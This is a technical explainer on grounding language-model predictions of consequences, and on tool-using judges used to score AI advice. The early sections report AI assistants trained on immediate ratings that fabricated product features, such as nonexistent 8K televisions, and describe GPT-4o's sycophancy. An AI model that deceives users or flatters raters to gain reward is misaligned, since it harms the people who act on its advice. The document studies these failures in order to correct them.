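# Grounding language-model predictions of consequences in evidence, calculations and domain models

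## Judging advice by its predicted consequences

Consequence-based evaluation of AI advice scores an answer by what would happen to a person who followed it, rather than by how good the answer looks. Developers can rarely wait to see whether a diet worked or a loan went bad, so they have a language model predict the outcome and score the advice on that prediction. The *assistant* (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) is the model that gives the advice. A *consequence simulator* is a language model that predicts what would happen if someone took an action or followed advice. The *judge* turns the predicted outcome into a score, or into a preference between two answers. Often the same model is both simulator and judge.

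The judgement then depends on the prediction. Without outside input, a language model predicts from what training stored in its weights (the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour), and it can state a wrong outcome as fluently as a right one. *Grounding* means making the prediction depend on something outside the weights, such as retrieved text, a computation, or a domain model (a specialised calculator or simulator with a stated method).

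### Why on-the-spot ratings mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such picks to give high scores to the kind of answer raters like. Then they adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes these adjustments using new answers the assistant generates during training, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the raters' picks.

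The rater chooses at the end of the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. A rater who wants to reward useful advice therefore has to guess how things will turn out, mostly from the advice itself. For example, a shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution expects to be happy with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such guesses leads to a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring anything useful once it becomes a target. The assistant gets more reward for raising expectations than for improving outcomes. They call the resulting behavior "positive illusion", in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and plays down bad ones.

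OpenAI had something like this problem in April 2025. It added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the updated model became sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* gave an early assessment that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Another post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because this is a company's diagnosis of its own product and includes several possible causes, it is an illustration of the problem rather than strong evidence for it.

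*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators. However, a re-analysis found that the story passages in one task were cut off so early that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, an assistant can improve its ratings mainly by becoming more persuasive. With a newer model and the bugs fixed, RLHF on that task appeared to make the answers much more accurate. A fairer test would give the assistant the truth and check whether training on immediate ratings still teaches it to mislead.

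### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues ran a test of that kind and proposed a remedy, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the user talks with the assistant and makes a decision, a model simulates the consequences. The evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, rates the assistant only after this simulation. Training then uses the ratings as in ordinary RLHF.

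Their formal argument runs as follows. A conversation ends at step T, and the true value of the assistant is the expected sum of the rewards that the user collects from step T+1 onwards, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step. An evaluator who rates at step T estimates this sum from personal beliefs about the future, which the assistant has just had a chance to shape. An evaluator who waits N more steps can add up rewards that have actually arrived. What the second evaluator misses is the tail beyond step N, and the tail is small. When comparing two assistants, the error is at most

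γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most one unit, this comes to about 3.1 units after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50.

The bound covers rewards that arrive too late to count, but not errors that a simulator makes in the first N steps, because the hindsight in the proof comes from the real dynamics of the world. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) maintain, in the version published in *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. This has some merit, because if the assistant's claims cannot change the outcome shown, the assistant gains nothing by overselling, whether or not that outcome is accurate. But a rating based on an inaccurate outcome still rewards the wrong advice, and the argument also holds only if the simulator does not automatically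 accept the assistant's claims.

### The marketplace experiment

The main test was a simulated shop where a customer wants a product, such as a television, and three are on offer. Each product has eight attributes, such as resolution, refresh rate and the ability to play 3D films. Its description presents each attribute positively, negatively or not at all, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 profiles per product. The assistant sees the features, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants to pay as little as possible. During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings. In a separate check with 30 people on each of 10 scenarios, its preferences matched the human majority every time, and its purchases matched 95% of the time.

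Liang and colleagues could score each purchase exactly. Their "true utility" is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. An item with the feature scores 1 if price does not matter. Otherwise, its score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so buying a television for $1,807 when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,475 scores 0.82.

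They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, with PPO. After training on immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. True utility is negative only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. In one dialogue, the assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The facts were in the assistant's prompt, so the objection to the earlier reading task does not apply.

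With partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only some facts about the outcome, the rating fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to +0.18. DPO gave similar results, with a true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and +0.18 for partial hindsight. A customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would score 0, so +0.18 is a modest gain. However, 0 is also the best possible score in scenarios where no item qualifies. The change in honesty carried over to another task. Llama-3-8B, a sibling model, identified fabricated answers to general questions with an accuracy of 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after ordinary RLHF and 0.58 after the hindsight version.

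Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot right after choosing. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
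| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The top row shows that people rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, although one gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the other in none. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and how well those people did. But the study was narrow. Participants chose from a fixed menu of questions, the answers were ready-made, and the "long-term" outcome arrived within a session of about five minutes.

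### Where the outcomes came from

Little had to be simulated in this shop because, once the customer had chosen, the result could be read from a row in a small table, which showed, for example, whether the television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues write that the system provides "ground truth" information about the outcome after the decision, such as whether the purchased item meets the customer's criteria. The evaluator receives only part of this information under partial hindsight and all of it under "oracle" hindsight.

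Other passages of the same paper describe a world model that simulates both the customer's decision and its result with no privileged information about real outcomes. They also report that a smaller model simulated less accurately, though true utility stayed above zero even when that smaller model was the assistant's own. These descriptions are hard to reconcile fully, and the paper does not include the simulator's prompt. Most likely, the language model simulated the customer's behaviour and the facts about the product came from the table. If so, the marketplace simulator was already grounded, about as well as any simulator could be. The rise from −0.71 to +0.18 is then evidence for rating after a correct outcome, and much weaker evidence for rating after an outcome that a language model has made up.

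Even here, the evaluator could only penalize errors that showed up in the information it was given. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers qualified, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 one as the only choice. The customer bought it and got the racks. Partial hindsight covers only the item bought, so the feedback did not reflect the $180 the customer could have saved.

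The paper's other two settings, restaurant recommendations and online courses, use the same grid of eight attributes. Advice about health, work or money has no such grid. No database lists how leaving a job will affect a particular person, and the effects may take years to appear. People do act on such advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation with it.

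A user's immediate reaction can also differ from the later outcome even when no false claim has been made about a product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots that sought a relationship with users made them feel 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than chatbots that avoided one. After a month, there was no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). A judge relying on the immediate reaction would have preferred the relationship-seeking chatbot.

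### Language models as simulators in 2026

Simulation by language model has become routine in other parts of AI development. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey what they call text world models, which take a situation and a candidate action and output the next situation as text, such as a web page, a program's response or a user's reply. Developers train agents inside these simulations when the real environment is slow or costly, and rehearse conversations against simulated users. A deployed agent can also use a world model to predict the result of each action it is considering and reject bad ones before taking them. Some simulators retrieve documents before predicting, and in others the language model writes a program to make the prediction.

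Two papers from October 2026 come closer to judging advice. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, a four-billion-parameter model predicts how other people will respond to something a person might say or do. It outputs several groups of possible responses, each with a probability and numerical estimates of the outcome, and can add a group for all other responses. This format suits a judge better than a single story because someone can later compare the probabilities with what happened. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* trains an assistant to predict the user's reply to each of its drafts. The real user replies only to the draft they see, and a simulated user replies to the discarded ones, so the assistant learns partly from another model's guesses.

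*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests how accurate these simulators are. It trains a model on more than 10 million records of agents interacting with seven kinds of software environment, then compares the model's predictions with what the real environments returned. The model scored 58.71 out of 100, the highest of all the models tested and just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Web search was the hardest environment to simulate, with a best score of 37.82. Of the five qualities graded, three different grading models all rated format and internal consistency highest and factual accuracy lowest. The predictions were therefore more often plausible than correct, which is a problem when a judge will read them. Software is also a comparatively easy subject, since running a command again usually shows what it does.

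Simulated people can also be too polite and forgiving. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 language-model simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks, in which many of the simulators had this fault. If a simulated user puts up with poor advice, the assistant that gave it will look better than it should.

### Adding evidence, and measuring the gain

Grounding is meant to restore some of what the table provided in the marketplace. A simulator predicting the effect of combining two medicines can first *retrieve* the current prescribing guidance. To predict whether a household can afford a $250,000 mortgage at 6% over 30 years, it can run code to *compute* the monthly payment, about $1,499. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, it can use a *domain model*, in this case a clinical score that estimates yearly stroke risk from age and medical history.

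Whether any of this improves the predictions is an empirical matter, and where the real outcome eventually becomes known, the usual yardstick is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a simulator gives an 80% chance that a borrower will keep up the payments, which the borrower does, and a 60% chance that a patient's pain will ease within a week, which it does not:

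(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
(0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20

Lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so these two forecasts together are only slightly better than no information at all.

For each kind of grounding, we need to know how much it improves a predicted outcome and what it leaves unfixed. The mortgage calculator gives the right payment if it is given the right loan amount, interest rate and term, which a language model may have to pick out of a rambling conversation. The calculation doesn't cover whether the borrower will still have a job in three years, or how the family will feel about the smaller house. A simulator will usually predict those too, in the same paragraph and the same confident tone as the $1,499 payment.

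## Assembling a judge that uses tools

A judge that can use tools has to decide when to call one and what to do with the result. Suppose someone owes $6,000 on a credit card that charges 2% interest a month, and pays back $200 a month. An assistant advises moving the debt to a three-year loan at 1% a month. The judge could score this advice in seven steps.

1. Identify the action that the advice leads to. Here, the person takes the loan and clears the card. The simulator can assume that people do exactly what the assistant suggests, which keeps scores comparable, or it can predict what they would really do, which is more realistic but adds another guess. Two answers that lead to the same action should get the same score for consequences, however differently they read.

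2. Name the outcomes that matter, such as the monthly payment, the total interest, the date the debt ends and whether new debt builds up on the empty card. A fixed list puts every answer through the same test. A list that a model writes for each case can fit the person better, but it may leave out the one outcome that the advice makes worse. It helps to write the list before the model sees the advice. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, do this for software tasks, so that the work under review cannot narrow its own goal. The judge also needs the user's request. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, one model that did not see the request rated 98.9% of recordings as successful, whether or not they matched the request.

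3. Decide for each outcome whether a tool applies. The loan calculator covers the first three outcomes and nothing covers the fourth. Fixed rules make this choice predictable. A model that chooses freely can handle cases nobody foresaw, but can also skip a check or pick the wrong one. More tools cover more outcomes and create more chances to pick wrongly. Where no tool fits, the judge can predict unaided, mark the outcome as unchecked or try to build a tool.

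4. Extract the inputs. The calculator needs a balance, a rate and a payment, and the user may have mentioned only two of them. The judge can assume a typical value, which always produces an answer, or run a range of values, which shows how much the gap matters. It can also decline to call the tool, which avoids false precision but leaves the outcome to guesswork.

5. Call the tool, both for the advice and for the alternative. The loan costs $199 a month for 36 months, with $1,174 in interest. Staying with the card takes 47 months and costs about $3,255 in interest. A single call is cheap and easy to audit, while repeated calls let the model repair a failed program or try another scenario.

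6. Write the predicted outcome. In free prose, the simulator can connect the saving of about $2,080 with the risk that the card fills up again. Separate fields keep calculated figures apart from guesses, and a program can copy the figures in so that no model has to retype them.

7. Score it. An absolute score works for a single answer, and PPO needs one. A comparison only has to establish which of two outcomes is better, which is usually easier, and DPO needs nothing more.

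Most of the evidence on these choices comes from judges with the simpler task of picking the best of several finished answers.

### A fixed pipeline with a fallback

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea with a reward model called Themis. Themis first writes whether it needs a tool, then calls the tool, reads the result, explains what follows from it and outputs a score. It had seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google search. A single model trained to use all seven picked the better of two answers 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the same base model without tools.

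However, the test questions were built around the tools. Themis scored 100% on weather questions because it could look up the weather. On the Google search questions, which are the closest to open-ended advice, accuracy fell from 72.4% without tools to 64.9% with them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) later tested Themis on other data, where it scored 48.0–49.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They say their setup may have caused the low scores, and Themis's code tool expects unit tests that their data lacked.

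Their own system needs no training, so it works with any language model. It handles a pair of answers as follows:

- A model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether it "might benefit from running code". Its replies determine which tools run.
- The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for each. The code tool runs programs in OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write extra tests. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with instructions for checking arithmetic.
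- A model reads both answers along with all the tool results, and picks one.
- If no tool looks useful for either answer, an ordinary judge decides. If a tool looks useful for only one of the two, the system chooses between the two routes at random.

Findeis and colleagues compared this system with ordinary judges of different strength. The simple judge gets a short prompt asking which answer is better. The strong judge uses the prompt from ArenaHard, a public benchmark. That prompt contains detailed instructions and has the model write its own answer before judging. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the known correct choice.

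| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH (maths problems) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
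| RewardMATH (maths problems) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The first two rows show how much a tool's measured value depends on the baseline. The judge with fact-checking scores 18 points higher than the simple judge, but a better prompt alone gains 15 points, and the tools then add only two. The test used 100 pairs of answers, with one to three factual errors planted in one answer of each pair, so two points is about two pairs.

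The programming result is much larger and has a different cause. Ordinary judges did worse than chance. The correct programs were reference solutions and the wrong ones came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured writing that resembled their own. Running the programs overcame this preference. A judge of advice could have the same bias if it is a similar model to the assistant, but little advice can be run like a program.

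On some tasks, the tools did not help. Findeis and colleagues asked the judges to tell the correct solution from GPT-4o's wrong one on 116 school maths problems. The versions with tools reached only about 56% accuracy, and the ArenaHard judge without tools beat all of them. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. These judges had little room to improve, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code may add noise.

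The fallback limited the loss of agreement on general chat and safety questions, which these tools were not meant for. The system returned to the ordinary judge in 73.9% of those cases, and agreement fell by no more than about two points. On the long factual, programming and school maths tasks, it fell back in at most 2.2% of cases. Findeis and colleagues then inspected 30 of the errors made with tools on the general questions. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one to the refusal. In 18 of the 30, including six of those nine, the judge was also wrong without tools. The researchers recommend limiting each tool to a narrow set of cases where it is likely to help.

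They also tested the opposite design, in which GPT-4o had a code interpreter and web search and could choose when to use them. This did not notably improve results on any dataset, and with the ArenaHard prompt the model often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. Their early prototypes, which left more decisions to the model, had also been unreliable. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models are much better at using tools, so these results are weak evidence for a fixed pipeline today.

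### Training a judge to call tools

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to decide when to use a tool. Their system, TIR-Judge, has one tool, a Python interpreter. The model reasons in text, writes code, reads the output and continues, with up to three calls before it gives a verdict.

In one example, a user asked for a letter to a friend, written all in capitals and using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code and found 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second. The second also contained some lower-case text, and TIR-Judge correctly chose the first. The same base model without the tool counted 23 and 20, and chose the second.

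The training data are about 26,000 sets of answers where the better one is known. For each, the model makes several attempts at a judgement, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V),

where C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. V is 1 only if the output has the required format and all the code ran without errors within the three-call limit. A right verdict reached through broken code therefore earns 0.1, a right verdict with clean code earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. For safety and general chat questions, V is also 0 if the model calls the tool at all. This teaches the model when to leave the tool alone, which Findeis and colleagues handled with set questions.

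One version of TIR-Judge starts by imitating about 10,000 judgements by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns only from its own attempts. After a first round of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues sample four attempts per question and keep a correct, error-free one, preferring short attempts with few tool calls. They then train the original model to imitate the attempts they kept, and repeat the cycle. TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well as the version that started from Gemini's judgements.

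The table gives accuracy in choosing between two answers, always with the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, as the base.

| Benchmark | No tool | Tool, no training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (knowledge, maths, code, instructions) | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench (programming) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
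| RewardBench (general) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |

Without extra training, a small model gained almost nothing from the interpreter and sometimes did much worse with it. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also without extra training, rose from 74.8 to 78.0 on PPE Correctness when given the interpreter but fell from 93.4 to 90.1 on RewardBench.

TIR-Judge-Zero also had extra training in judging, so the tool doesn't account for all of the improvement in the last column. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool did better than this text-only judge on reasoning and instruction-following, but slightly worse on chat and safety. Much advice about health, work and relationships is more like chat than maths, so the tool may help less with judging it.

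The type of tool also matters. TIR-Judge-Zero uses a Python interpreter, which cannot verify facts such as whether a drug interaction is real. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, it averaged 73.4, against 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, a far larger model. It scored well above Claude Opus 4 on maths (84.1 to 74.9) but well below it on factual questions (64.8 to 82.7).

These experiments are also relevant to step 7. On PPE Correctness, TIR-Judge-Zero picked the better answer 75.7% of the time when given both together. When it scored each answer separately, the better answer got the higher score 70.3% of the time. Comparison was more accurate, but a developer can't use it to find out whether both pieces of advice are bad.

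*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the contribution of the tool from that of the procedure around it. Its judge breaks a maths solution into steps and checks them twice, once from the premises to the conclusion and once backwards. It then picks the best of 128 attempted solutions. On the MATH500 benchmark, the base model's choices were correct 72.4% of the time. The trained judge reached 77.4% without a tool and 79.0% with Python. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions, the figures were 51.9%, 55.1% and 57.4%. More than half of the gain on both sets came from the training and the procedure. The full judge used 8,349 tokens (word fragments) per judgement, against 2,560 for the base model, and took almost three times as long. Training an assistant takes many thousands of judgements, so the extra tokens and time may make such a judge impractical.

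### When a check cannot be run

A fallback judge's verdict looks the same whether or not anything was checked, which is a drawback for grounding. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent can instead build a tool when none fits. It writes a Python checker for tasks with a definite answer, and for matters of taste it finds an existing reward model online and turns it into a tool. This would help with an unusual loan, but not with predicting whether someone will start using a credit card again, because a newly downloaded model has no better information about that person than the judge has.

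Sun and colleagues use a verdict that shows when a required check could not be completed. Language models in different roles list the claims in a piece of work, set the required checks, run them and audit the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass directly. If the available checks succeed but a necessary one is impossible, the verdict is "partial". If a check crashes, the verdict is "unverified" unless another check has already refuted the work.

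They tested this on 89 computing tasks with five recorded attempts each. The choice between attempts mattered in only 36 tasks, which had both successful and failed attempts. The judge ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of those 36, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only read the transcripts. The scoring probably favors the new judge somewhat, because a tie for first place counted as correct if any of the tied attempts was successful, and the new judge's few possible verdicts produce more ties than a fine-grained score does.

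The six misses show that a judge can still err when a program computes the verdict. In two, the judge approved failed work because its checks relied on what the agent had left behind. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check. When Sun and colleagues attached the judge to an agent at work, the job took about ten times as long.

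Often the difficulty is that the request is ambiguous. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, a judge that scores the reasoning behind programming answers and can search the web to verify technical claims. In a second step, VERA rates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles that ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4 and h is below 0.5, the score drops by a × (1 − 2h). For example, a confident answer to a vague question, with a = 0.8 and h = 0.25, loses 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

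The search improved results more than this penalty did. With both parts, sound reasoning outscored faulty reasoning 69% of the time on one set of tasks. Removing the search lowered this to 65%, and removing the penalty lowered it to 66%. On a second set, which had only 21 sound examples, the figure fell from 64% to 48% without the search and to 63% without the penalty. A penalty like this could still be useful for advice, where users often leave out their income, their medical history or their reason for asking.

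How much a judge gains from tools varies widely. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that combines published scores with new runs, found uneven gains, and in *AgentHorizon* tools improved some judges and had no effect on others. A developer therefore has to test each combination of judge, tool and task against a well-prompted judge without tools.

### From checking an answer to predicting an outcome

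All these judges examine something that already exists, such as a program they can run or a tower whose height they can look up. A consequence judge has to predict something that has not happened, so only part of their design applies to it.

Routing, calling the tool and comparing two results (steps 3, 5 and 7) carry over to a consequence judge with little change, as does the advice to keep each tool to a narrow domain. A wrongly chosen tool could do the same harm here as in the refusal example, by giving a correct answer to a question that does not matter much.

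Extraction is harder when the judge has to predict consequences. It can check a program by passing the whole program to the interpreter, but to predict what a loan will do, it needs facts about a person, some of which are not in the conversation. The experiments above give little information about how well a model would do steps 1, 2 and 6, because these steps have no real counterpart in a system that checks finished answers. In such a system, the action has already been taken, the standard is correctness and there is no future to describe.

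TIR-Judge's training method is only partly suited to training a judge of advice. TIR-Judge learned from 26,000 examples with a known right choice, but the results of advice may take years to appear, and then only for the option the person took. Developers could train a judge this way on questions whose outcomes arrive quickly, such as whether a payment goes through, but the skill might not extend to questions with slower outcomes.

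Sun and colleagues' rule that a missing check never counts as a pass is a sensible precaution for software, but it works less well for advice. Almost every prediction about advice would be rated "partial" at best, and a judge that ranked "partial" below "verified" would favour advice whose results are easy to calculate. An assistant trained on those scores might learn to recommend a refinancing plan to someone who mainly needs help with overspending. The judge should instead give each unchecked outcome a probability, which can be tested later with the Brier score.

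In the credit card example, the calculator's figure of $2,080 is right if the person makes every payment and charges nothing more to the card. A new balance of $6,000 would cost $120 a month in interest, which would cancel the saving in about 17 months. So whether the advice was good depends mostly on the fourth outcome, which has no tool.

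## Retrieving evidence before simulating an outcome

Most consequences of advice, unlike loan repayments, can't be calculated with a formula. Before predicting them, a simulator can retrieve any available descriptions of how the relevant system works, or records of what happened when other people did something similar.

A document such as a software manual or a benefits handbook describes the rules of a system. It covers actions nobody has tried, but gives only the results its writers expected. A record of a past case gives a situation, an action and the result. Records can show things that no manual mentions, such as how sellers react to a low offer, though the next seller may react differently. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe an approach between these two, in which a model condenses many records into short rules. The rules apply more widely than any single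 record if the model condensed the records correctly.

The most careful tests of retrieval for simulators come from software and text games, where the result of an action appears at once. (Searching the news to forecast world events is a separate problem.)

### From a question to a prediction

Suppose a tenant's heating is broken, and an assistant advises the tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it. The simulator first needs a search query. The user's own words, such as "heating's out and he won't answer", don't mention rent or eviction, so a language model rewrites them as a full question about what happens to a tenant in that city who withholds rent over a broken boiler. The query has to include the advised action, or the search will find pages about boilers instead of pages about withholding rent.

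The next step is an embedding search. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program converts the query in the same way and returns the passages with the most similar lists, usually measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space). This is fast enough for millions of passages, but it finds passages on the same topic as the query, which may not answer it. For a question about withholding rent, a page about rent increases could score as well as one about withholding rent.

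A language model can then rerank the best few dozen passages by reading them alongside the query, which removes many that only look relevant. Doing this for the whole collection would be too slow.

Finally, in the conditioning step, the top few passages go into the simulator's prompt with the situation and the action. The prompt should state which source takes priority when sources disagree. In *MemWM* (2026), a simulator for text games and online shopping, anything visible in the current case overrides the retrieved material. By the same rule, a clause that the tenant has copied from the lease would override a general guide to renting. Removing the retrieved material from the prompt made *MemWM*'s predictions less accurate in all three test environments, so the simulator was using it.

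### Tutorials for a computer-use simulator

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, built a simulator of this kind for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They first tested what three language models from 2024 and early 2025 could predict unaided. Given a web page and an action, the models chose the real next page over a similar one 77–86% of the time. They correctly identified which of two partial attempts at a task was making progress 84–87% of the time. But when the models planned a whole task from the start, only 50–65% of the plans matched how the software worked.

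The models did far better with tutorials to read. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 50% to 90%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 55% to 85%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 65% to 95%. There were 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. For each task, the researchers selected by hand the passage that explained how to do it, and a language model judged whether the plan agreed with that passage. The paper does not specify whether the models had to find the passage or were given it. Either way, every task had a suitable passage, which was also the answer key. The result shows that a model can follow instructions it has read, and it is close to a best case for retrieval.

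The full system is a tougher test because it has to find its own tutorials. It works as follows:

1. A model rewrites the user's goal as a query. For example, "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about how to fork the ChatGPT repository in GitLab. It also replaces personal details such as file names with general descriptions. That suits software help, but in legal or medical advice a personal detail may decide which rule applies.
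2. The system searches more than 30,000 passages from WikiHow and official help pages, reranks the results and keeps the top five. It does this once per task.
3. At each step of the task, the agent proposes several possible actions. For each one, the simulator reads the tutorials and describes the next few screens in a single pass of reasoning. WebDreamer, an earlier simulator without tutorials, needs new model calls for every step it looks ahead.
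4. A model reads all the predicted sequences together and ranks the actions from most to least promising (listwise ranking). The agent takes the first.

Mei and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| | OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL | WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL |
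|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28.5 | 26.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| Agent that reads tutorials | 27.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| Agent with WebDreamer | 31.2 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 24.5 |
| Agent with R-WoM | 38.5 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 28.5 |

The headline gains of up to 23.4% on OSWorld and 16.3% on WebArena are relative to the next-best method, and amount to 7.3 and 4.0 percentage points. Mei and colleagues measured them using whatever the search returned, but only on tasks with a matching tutorial, which left about a quarter of OSWorld's 361 tasks and 113 of WebArena's 301 task templates. The search placed the hand-picked passage in its top five more than 85% of the time on one benchmark and more than 90% on the other. The agents completed still more tasks when the researchers gave them that passage directly.

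For OSWorld tasks without a tutorial, a language model wrote about 1,300 substitute tutorials from 2,000 recordings of agents working on other tasks. Using these tutorials, R-WoM beat the next-best method by two to three points. WebDreamer completed fewer tasks than the agent alone with two of the three models tested in this setting.

Some of R-WoM's lead over WebDreamer comes from listwise ranking, which compares predicted outcomes with each other, rather than from tutorials. WebDreamer scores each predicted outcome 0, 0.5 or 1, so several plausible outcomes often tie. When Mei and colleagues replaced R-WoM's ranking with such scores, success on OSWorld fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. Their only ungrounded comparison was WebDreamer, so they never tested R-WoM with just the tutorials removed. A developer who wants a better judge could try listwise ranking first, since it needs no documents.

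The simulators also stopped being useful after a few steps. WebDreamer did best when it simulated about two steps ahead, and R-WoM about three. Many consequences of advice take far more steps than that to appear.

In one failed search, a user asked for employees' ages, calculated from their birthdays, and got instructions for formatting dates and times. The user had described a result, but the manual was organised by operation. This problem is likely to be common with advice, because people who ask for it also tend to describe the result they want, such as less debt or better sleep.

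Irrelevant tutorials seemed to do little harm. Mei and colleagues report that WebDreamer also failed every task that R-WoM failed after an unsuccessful search. However, the tasks for which the search failed may have been unusually easy. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL completed 11 of these 17 tasks (65%), compared with 28.5% of tasks overall.

### Past cases or further training

In *How to Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) retrieve records instead of manuals. An agent first explores an environment and stores each step as a situation, an action and what happened next. To predict the result of a new action, the simulator reads the five most similar stored steps. The alternative is to fine-tune the simulator, which means training it further on the same records so that its weights capture the patterns.

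They compared the two methods in five text environments:

- ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge
- TextWorld, a set of generated quests
- WebShop, a simulated online store
- Sotopia, where the agent negotiates with a partner who has hidden information
- Chameleon, a word game in which one player bluffs

The agent proposes five actions, the simulator predicts what each would lead to, and the agent's own language model rates each prediction from 1 to 10. The agent then takes the action with the highest rating. A consequence judge uses almost the same procedure, and in this experiment the agent's later success or failure shows directly whether the choice was good.

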